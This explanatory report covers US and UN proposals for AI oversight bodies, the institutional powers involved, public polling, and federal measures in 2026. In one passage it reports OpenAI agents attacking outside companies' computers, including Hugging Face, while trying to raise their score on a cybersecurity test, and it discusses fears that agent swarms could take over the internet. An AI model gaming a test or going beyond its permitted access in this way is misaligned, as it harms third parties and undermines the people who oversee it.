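# Proposals for a US AI oversight body and for putting AI risk on the United Nations agenda

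## What kinds of oversight body are being proposed?

An AI oversight body is a public body whose job is to examine AI development, whether or not it can issue orders. In the United States, the proposals range from a temporary study commission to an agency that could forbid the release of a model. At the United Nations, they range from a panel of scientists, which already exists, to a treaty with its own inspectors.

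Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Because the most capable models keep changing, a legal text has to specify which ones it covers, and each bill or treaty draft does this differently. A common method is to set a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

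The dangers in question are misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Misuse could involve a person using a model to help make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Both are standard examples of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Concentration of power is a separate worry because it requires neither an accident nor a criminal. A company or government with sole command of the best systems might gain a lead that nobody else could check. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group convened by the Secretary-General, touches on the last two dangers. It states that nobody yet understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs, and that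 AI development concentrates power and wealth on a global scale.

People who fear engineered viruses will tend to want a strong body that can stop a release. Those worried about concentrated power may want one too, but they have reason to ask who would control it.

### Four functions

Suppose a company finishes a model that may be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Assessing evidence means finding out whether it can. Setting standards means deciding how much help is too much and which tests a developer must run. Checking compliance, usually called verification when it happens between countries, means determining whether the company ran those tests on this model and reported the results honestly. Enforcing requires the power to block the release, order a repair or impose a fine if the company cheated.

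One body can perform all four functions, but governments sometimes split them on purpose. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while only the Federal Aviation Administration can turn a recommendation into a rule. The split leaves the investigators free to criticise the regulator, but it also means a good recommendation can go unused for years.

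The table gives the usual form of each type. The founding text of a particular body can grant it more or less.

| Type of body | Assess evidence | Set standards | Check compliance | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory commission (temporary) | Yes, its main task | Recommends only | No | No |
| Congressional committee | Yes, through hearings and subpoenas | Drafts bills, which Congress may or may not pass | Case by case, through investigations | No |
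| Executive task force | Yes | Proposes policy for agencies | Only through agencies that have the power | Only through agencies that have the power |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes, binding rules within its statute | Yes, through inspections and audits | Yes, through orders and penalties |
| International scientific panel | Yes, its main task | No, though others may build on its findings | No | No |
| International inspectorate | Yes, from its own inspections | Technical rules, within its treaty | Yes, in states that have accepted inspection | Reports breaches; states decide what to do |

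Bodies that only assess are the easiest to create, because they don't threaten any company's business or any country's sovereignty. The UN AI Advisory Body mostly recommended bodies of this kind. Its first three recommendations were a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards.

### Where US bodies get their powers

Creating a federal regulator with power over private companies requires an act of Congress. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass a bill in the same words, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any pending bill that has not passed by early January 2027.

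A congressional committee normally belongs to one chamber. It can hold hearings, subpoena documents and testimony, publish its findings and draft legislation. A select committee, which a chamber sets up for a special purpose, has whichever of these powers the chamber grants in the resolution that creates it.

A committee could publicly question the chief executive of the company with the doubtful model and subpoena the test results. If the company withheld them, the chamber could vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. The offence would be defying the subpoena, not building an unsafe model. The committee could not order the company to retrain the model or keep it off the market, because that would be making or enforcing law, which a committee cannot do alone. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that had let a single chamber reverse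 the executive branch's decisions in deportation cases. The Court held that even a whole chamber cannot change people's legal rights without the other chamber's agreement and without presenting the measure to the president. A committee can still use publicity and the threat of legislation, and companies sometimes yield to those.

By executive order, a president can set up a task force without asking Congress, and can tell agencies what to study, what to buy and how to use the powers they already have. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI announced on 4 October 2026, is one such body ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). But a president cannot create new powers over private firms. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither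 Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority. A later president can also abolish a task force by signing an order.

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. A regulator is an agency with legal power to set binding rules, inspect and penalise. It normally publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. The strongest power it might have is licensing, which bars anyone from developing or releasing a model until a public authority approves it. An agency without regulatory powers can still test models, but only if developers agree to give it access.

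### Where UN bodies get their powers

The UN deals with states, so none of its organs can summon or fine an AI developer. A UN decision affects a company only when a government acts on it. Article 2 of the UN Charter also bars the organisation from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, but it can only make recommendations to states, which they are free to ignore. Recommendations on peace and security need the support of two-thirds of the states voting. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own affairs. It can create subsidiary bodies, and it approves the budget and divides the cost among the members. In August 2025 it created the Independent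 International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly can therefore create and fund a body that assesses AI without the consent of every major power, but it cannot oblige any of them to open a laboratory to that body.

The Security Council can bind UN member states, at least on paper, because under Article 25 of the Charter they all agree to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. An abstention does not count as a veto.

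Before the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, it must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. That wording does not exclude AI. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by an independent research group in New York, treats the determination as a political decision. Over time, the Council has extended "threat to the peace" from wars between states to terrorism, pandemics and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 of 2004, which required every state to adopt laws against the acquisition of such weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups, is probably the nearest precedent for a binding resolution on AI misuse.

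The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, could each veto a binding Security Council resolution on AI. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on peaceful settlement, not enforcement, and by Security Council Report's count no member has abstained under that rule since 1960. Security Council Report also describes a "hidden veto", in which sponsors never formally table a draft because they expect a permanent member to block it. A failed attempt at a binding AI resolution might therefore leave no public record.

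Much of what the Council adopts does not bind anyone either. The word "decides" marks a binding decision and "calls upon" marks a recommendation, and one resolution can contain both. Security Council Report warns that this wording is not an exact guide. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that whether a resolution is binding depends on its language, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions that the Council invoked.

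The Council has done little to regulate weapons in general. Article 26 makes it responsible for planning a system to regulate armaments, and in 1947 it set up a commission on conventional arms. The Soviet Union withdrew in 1950, citing a dispute over who should represent China, and the Council dissolved the commission two years later. According to Security Council Report, the Council has played no substantive part in arms regulation of this kind since.

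The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and has no vote in either body. The office can commission reports and bring people together, but it has only one formal power beyond that. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace and security. The new Secretary-General will have that power on taking office in January 2027.

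Inspection powers would most likely have to come from a treaty. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and those states can create a body with whatever powers they agree on. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, rests on agreements of this kind. But a state that dislikes the terms can stay out. Strengthening the General Assembly instead would require amending the UN Charter, and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify the amendment.

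### How an item reaches a UN agenda

Getting an item onto the UN General Assembly's agenda is comparatively easy. The Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* require the provisional agenda to include every item a member state proposes. The Secretary-General circulates this agenda at least sixty days before the session opens in September, and states can request supplementary items until thirty days before the opening. These two stages fall in July and August, according to the calendar that UNITAR, the UN's training institute, gives diplomats.

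After that, an item can be added only if it is "important and urgent" and a majority of the states voting agree. The Assembly then can't consider it until at least seven days have passed and a committee has reported on it, unless two-thirds vote to move faster. A government that wanted a new item on AI risk in December 2026 would have to take this route or wait for the session that opens in September 2027.

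The sponsor attaches an explanatory memorandum and, if possible, a draft resolution, whichever route it takes. The General Committee, made up of the Assembly's president, its 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees, recommends whether to include the item, reject it or leave it for a later session. The Assembly makes the final decision, and no state has a veto. A single state can also request a special session. If a majority of members agree within thirty days, the Assembly must then convene within fifteen days.

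Rule 2 of the Security Council's rules (United Nations, *Chapter I*) requires the Council's president to call a meeting when any Council member requests one. The president must also call one if a UN member brings a dispute or a dangerous situation to the Council, or if the Secretary-General uses Article 99. In practice, presidents sometimes decline to call a meeting on which the members disagree, according to Security Council Report. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard book on Council procedure, found in *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified or suspended?* (2019) that the large majority of items now come from informal agreement on a monthly calendar.

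Every formal Security Council meeting begins by adopting its agenda, so if a member objects to an item, the dispute is settled then. The vote is procedural and needs nine votes to pass. The United Nations confirms in its guide to the rules that permanent members cannot veto procedural matters.

The nine votes needed to adopt a Council agenda can still be hard to find. In *Procedural vote blocks briefing in formal Council meeting on human rights in Syria*, Sievers and Daws (2018) describe how seven members wanted the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on Syria on 19 March 2018. Russia objected that human rights were a matter for another UN body, in Geneva, and China argued similarly. Eight members voted for the agenda, four voted against and three abstained, so the meeting ended before the briefing began. He gave the briefing shortly afterwards at an informal gathering. Opponents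 of an AI item could similarly argue that the subject belongs to the Assembly or to the UN's technical agencies, and they would need only seven of the fifteen members to vote no or abstain.

Putting AI on a UN agenda only allows it to be discussed. In the General Assembly, this leads to a debate and perhaps a resolution, which is only a recommendation to states. In the Security Council, the item joins a list of matters of which the Council is "seized", and some have stayed there for decades without a decision. Under a procedure from 2008, items that the Council has not discussed for three years drop off unless a state asks to keep them. The nine votes that put AI on the Council's agenda would not be enough for a binding decision if a permanent member voted no. Council attention can also limit what the Assembly does. Under Article 12 of the Charter, the Assembly may not make recommendations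 on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it unless the Council asks, although the Assembly has come to read that restriction narrowly.

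## Who has called for a US oversight body, and for what reasons?

Lawyers wrote the first detailed proposals for a US oversight body between 2014 and 2017. They were worried about AI in driverless cars, drones and software that scored people for loans or bail. Technology executives and senators took up the idea later. Some wanted a body to study AI before anyone wrote rules, while others wanted one that could refuse permission to build or release a system.

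### Proposals from 2014 to 2023

In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published "The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission" through the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The commission's engineers and lawyers would have advised other agencies, Congress and the courts on problems such as how to test a driverless car, but it would have had no power to regulate. Calo complained that Washington dealt with robots piecemeal, with each agency having to build up its own expertise from very little. For example, when some Toyota cars seemed to accelerate by themselves, the Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA to find out whether the electronics were the cause.

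In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016, Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be optional, but a company that sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning that it would have to pay for any harm the system caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. For a certified system, victims would have to prove negligence. Scherer chose this indirect method partly because he thought officials would find it hard to see AI development, since a few people in different places could do it with little equipment. That is less true of frontier models, whose training needs very large data centres.

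Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) called for an agency that would sort algorithms by risk, set standards for them, and require approval before sale only for the most dangerous. The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Tutt argued that some algorithms resemble drugs because even experts struggle to predict or explain their effects and victims may be unable to trace the harm, so lawsuits alone would work badly.

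Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and co-founded OpenAI, told US state governors in July 2017 that AI was a rare case in which regulation should come before the harm. He said the regulator's first job should be to learn about AI. In a 2018 interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, he proposed a government committee that would spend a year or two gaining insight, then write rules in consultation with industry.

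In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. But in May 2025, when another Senate committee asked him about a system of prior government approval, he called the idea disastrous.

In September 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman that year, published a framework for legislation. They wanted an independent oversight body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The National AI Commission Act, which Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo had introduced in the House in June, would have set up only a temporary commission to review how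 the government handled AI and recommend what new structures it needed. Each party would have chosen half of its twenty members. Congress enacted neither plan.

### What changed in 2026

For years Anthropic, now a leading developer, asked for less than Altman or the two senators had. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take, and that detailed rules would probably create pointless paperwork while missing the real hazards. It therefore supported state laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation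 Administration. Models above a compute threshold would be tested for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of research that could worsen the other three. Either a public agency or government-authorised private evaluators could do the testing, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks.

An accident that summer made the case more urgent. While trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the computers of outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than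 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

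In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the Hugging Face attack, though it did little damage, suggested to him what a more capable swarm might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

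Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

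On 30 November Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. But he now wants the government to have broader powers than he did in June. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that his principles would let the government block a company's internal training and use of a model as well as its commercial release. A "speed limit" would restrict the use of a much more capable model to build its successors, perhaps through a waiting period.

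Other laboratory heads supported the September essay within hours, though in very general terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. None of these statements endorses a particular agency. On 1 December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the response to Amodei's legislative proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

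Politicians disagreed more openly. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems, and that Lieu privately suggested a select committee to his party's leaders. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Trump's administration later moved some way towards the position of Amodei, who says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed.

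The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will control them from January. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) reads the result as a vote for AI guardrails. Lori Trahan is a Democratic representative with her own AI bill, so she has an interest in that reading. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September, found that the party had a significant advantage on the issue, which gives her reading some support. But people vote on many issues, and polling before the election still put AI behind inflation and the economy.

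Winning control of both chambers of Congress may not be enough either. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything that passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate, having seen the consequences of inaction.

### What the polls asked

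Most Americans want more regulation of AI. How many want a new federal body is less certain, because pollsters have described it in different ways. In August 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 56% of voters favoured a federal agency regulating AI and 14% opposed it, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Three years later a Harris poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74% of voters wanted AI regulated by a "bipartisan government agency", according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) of 2 October. The word "bipartisan" makes almost any agency sound better, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure a rise in support.

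An earlier survey by the AI Policy Institute for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described a much stricter body. Companies would have to adopt safety measures for advanced models and get approval from a government board before deployment. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported this, 7% preferred no regulation, and 20% were unsure. Transformer's poll of December 2026, part of the same series on the 2028 election as Trahan's article, has the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". Support for a slowdown does not settle the choice between designs, because several kinds of body could carry one out, or companies could agree on one without a new body.

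Public support seems to survive the most common objection, that rules would help China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed on 3–7 April 2026 preferred stricter regulation, even when the question said it might mean giving up the US lead. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, but others have obtained similar results. In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland, 2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured all five domestic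 proposals put to them.

Americans are much less sure who should regulate AI than whether it should be regulated. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, with majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) in favour of more. Asked whom they trusted to regulate AI, respondents put independent experts outside both government and industry first, a description that excludes a federal agency. A poll that month by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either party to manage AI. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News survey of registered voters from the previous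 December, in which eight in ten favoured careful development but they agreed little on who should regulate it. The public would therefore probably welcome some oversight body, but might well distrust the one that was created.

### The arguments for a body, and the replies

The public mostly knows only what a developer chooses to publish about how its model behaved in testing. Outsiders cannot easily check Amodei's claim that AI is now accelerating AI research, for example, because the evidence is inside a few companies. They also could not have known from public information how close OpenAI's agents were to attacking another company. An oversight body with a right of access could examine the evidence directly.

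The best reply is that officials may not know enough to regulate AI well. Amodei's June essay gives two versions of this argument. One comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that regulators lack the scattered information needed to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new, and that by the time they are clear, it may be too late to manage them easily. A law written too early could lock in the wrong target. A Lawfare analysis similarly warns that the definitions of AI in proposed bills may not fit later models.

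This is a strong objection to detailed rules that only Congress can change, but it hardly applies to a body that investigates, and Musk's committee was more or less a response to it. Waiting to learn is also risky, though. A committee that started in January 2027 and took two years would report in January 2029, long after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet.

One argument for oversight is that a company may have too little financial incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm to society is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion because it can lose only what it has. If it could remove the risk for $2 billion, doing so would benefit society but lose money for its shareholders. The legal economist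 Steven Shavell used this kind of reasoning in 1984 to explain why safety regulation is sometimes needed alongside liability.

Defenders of existing law can argue that courts already make companies pay for the harm they cause, without anyone having to predict it, and that prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes. If existing law were enough, there would be little reason to create any new body, even a study commission, which would have little left to recommend. Existing law may be enough for ordinary harms, but it looks weak for a catastrophe, because a court acts only after the damage and a bankrupt company cannot pay for it. Congress could partly address this by requiring insurance, without creating an AI regulator, but insurers would struggle to price an event that has never happened.

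Competition makes the incentives worse. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each fears being the only one that does. In his November essay, quoted by Stanton, Amodei warns that the public is at risk even if most frontier companies operate safely, because "all it takes is the defection of one company". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid the companies from agreeing to slow down together. A public body could impose the same rule on all of them.

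Critics suspect that the companies asking for such rules expect to profit from them. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they didn't, it would show that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for the industry's own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that keep every company in its current position benefit the leader, and a large company can pay for audits that might put a small one out of business.

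Anthropic has since done a little of what Sacks demanded. It now waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research on improving later models, and it put off training its next model from November to January. This shows that a leading company can slow down alone, at least briefly, but not that it would do so for a year with a rival close behind.

The charge of regulatory capture applies mainly to licensing and to rules that incumbents help write. A threshold that exempts smaller developers reduces the problem, although a newcomer would still face the full burden just as it began to catch up. The charge is much weaker against a congressional inquiry, which cannot keep a competitor out of the market. Karpf himself does not conclude that government should stay out. He thinks an outright race among a handful of unconstrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes,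 and he objects to letting them police themselves.

China complicates the argument from competition, because a US regulator could hold back every American company but no Chinese ones. Amodei accepts this, writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their present lead. He wants tight controls on chip exports to protect that lead. The risk of falling behind China counts against any US body meant to impose a long slowdown, unless other countries agree to something similar, but it is a weak objection to one that collects incident reports or runs tests lasting a few weeks.

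Calo's original argument, that no existing agency is responsible for all of AI, has become stronger as models have become more general. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration reviews it in aircraft. A frontier model can both give medical advice and write attack software, but neither agency has a general power to examine it before release. However, specialist agencies understand the harms in their own fields better than a new body would, and Congress could give an existing office wider powers much faster than it could build an agency. This objection is fairly convincing for particular uses of AI, but less so for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which come from the model itself rather than from any one industry's use of it. It also applies only to proposals for a new, all-purpose agency, since extending an existing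 one would also create oversight.

Finally, regulation may slow useful work. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) urges pragmatic members of both parties to unite around faster adoption and American leadership, instead of joining those who want to constrain the pace of development. Delay does harm people, even though the victims are hard to identify. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to be approved, and he wants approval to be faster. For a frontier model, which may have a successor within months, even a one-year review would amount to a ban. The objection is therefore serious for any body that must approve models before release, especially one without a deadline. A body that only investigates or receives reports would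 take up some of developers' staff time, but it would not keep a useful model from anyone.

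## What federal oversight of advanced AI exists now?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to have frontier models tested or approved before release. The government has a testing office that works by agreement with developers, a secret review procedure that it describes as voluntary, a short pact between the president and six companies, and a White House task force. In June, however, it used an export law to force two models off the market.

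### The testing office

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. No statute created the institute, and it couldn't demand anything from a company. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it and its British counterpart tested one new model from each company.

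In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said its standards would no longer limit innovators, and he directed it to focus on national security: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the assessment of foreign models. CAISI still tests American companies' unreleased models only when the companies agree, and it cannot delay a release because of the results.

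The Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't need a developer's consent to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

CAISI has always been small. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in 2024, while Britain had started its own with £100 million. Yet there is a good case for the government doing some of this testing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing environments that no company can replicate. A company testing whether its model would help someone build a chemical weapon may not be allowed to see the information it needs to do so properly.

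### Review before release

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led the White House to want more than CAISI's agreements. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they can help choose those partners. The order does not name CAISI, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST.

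The tests that decide which models are covered measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus, but was poor at breaking into computers, would fall outside the review. The order also explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement for permission before release. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue over a review that took 40 days.

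On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which removed them from public access. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June but began with a small group of partners instead. Its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI approval for the general release, which followed the next day. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

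In early August officials showed a draft of the full framework to companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but declined to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes reported terms that would keep models in high-security environments during the review and limit access by the developer's own employees. If those terms survived, the review would also restrict a company's internal use of its model, which most earlier proposals did not.

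*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Transformer's newsletter of 4 December, describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. It doesn't explain the basis for this description, which is probably the events of June and July. GPT-5.6 fits the description, because OpenAI held it back until the government agreed. The government restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and then let the models return, which is also a kind of approval. The Google case shows only that the government had early access. These cases all date from the summer, and because the framework is secret, outsiders have no official account of how the government has treated models since.

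A company can lawfully refuse to submit a model, because the June order makes submission voluntary. OpenAI could also have turned down the request to limit its launch. By contrast, a company that breaks an export control can face heavy fines, and executives who wilfully break one can face up to 20 years in prison.

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country or reach a foreign national inside it. The Act gives no general power over what an American company sells to Americans. But an online model has users all over the world, and a company that can't reliably sort them by nationality may have to block everyone. This is probably why an export control also removed a product from the US market.

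This arguably stretches the law. The Commerce Department had long treated the use of software over the internet as a service, which export rules do not cover, and had focused on transfers of the software itself. But a developer would struggle to challenge the government on this point, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The developer could only bring constitutional claims or make the difficult argument that officials plainly exceeded the statute. A company may therefore refuse the review, but the government has a strong means of retaliating if it does.

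Lawyers seem to have drawn the same practical conclusion. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a note by the law firm Skadden, suggests that companies consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access when they plan releases.

### The September order and the accord

On 29 September Trump signed an order and announced an industry pact, which are easy to confuse because both use the term "super intelligence". The order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), is about vocabulary. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies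 to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The order imposes no duties on developers. The definition could matter later only if Congress adopted it. Congress has already defined artificial intelligence by statute, and Trump's AI order of January 2025 relied on that definition.

The pact is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (which is part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

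- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them

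The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, and Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On paper this is broader than the June review, because it covers biological and chemical risks and applies throughout training. But the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and Mascellino's account mentions no requirement that the company share them with the government or the public. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, and Congress created a board to inspect them after Enron collapsed in 2001, but no such body inspects AI auditors.

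A public promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that cost them money. A company that advertised compliance with the accord while it had no working controls might be liable for the false claim, but it would not be liable for withdrawing openly.

### The Super Intelligence Force

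Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow it up. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names two heads, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. The other members include the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) also lists Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, as leaders. The force has no statutory authority.

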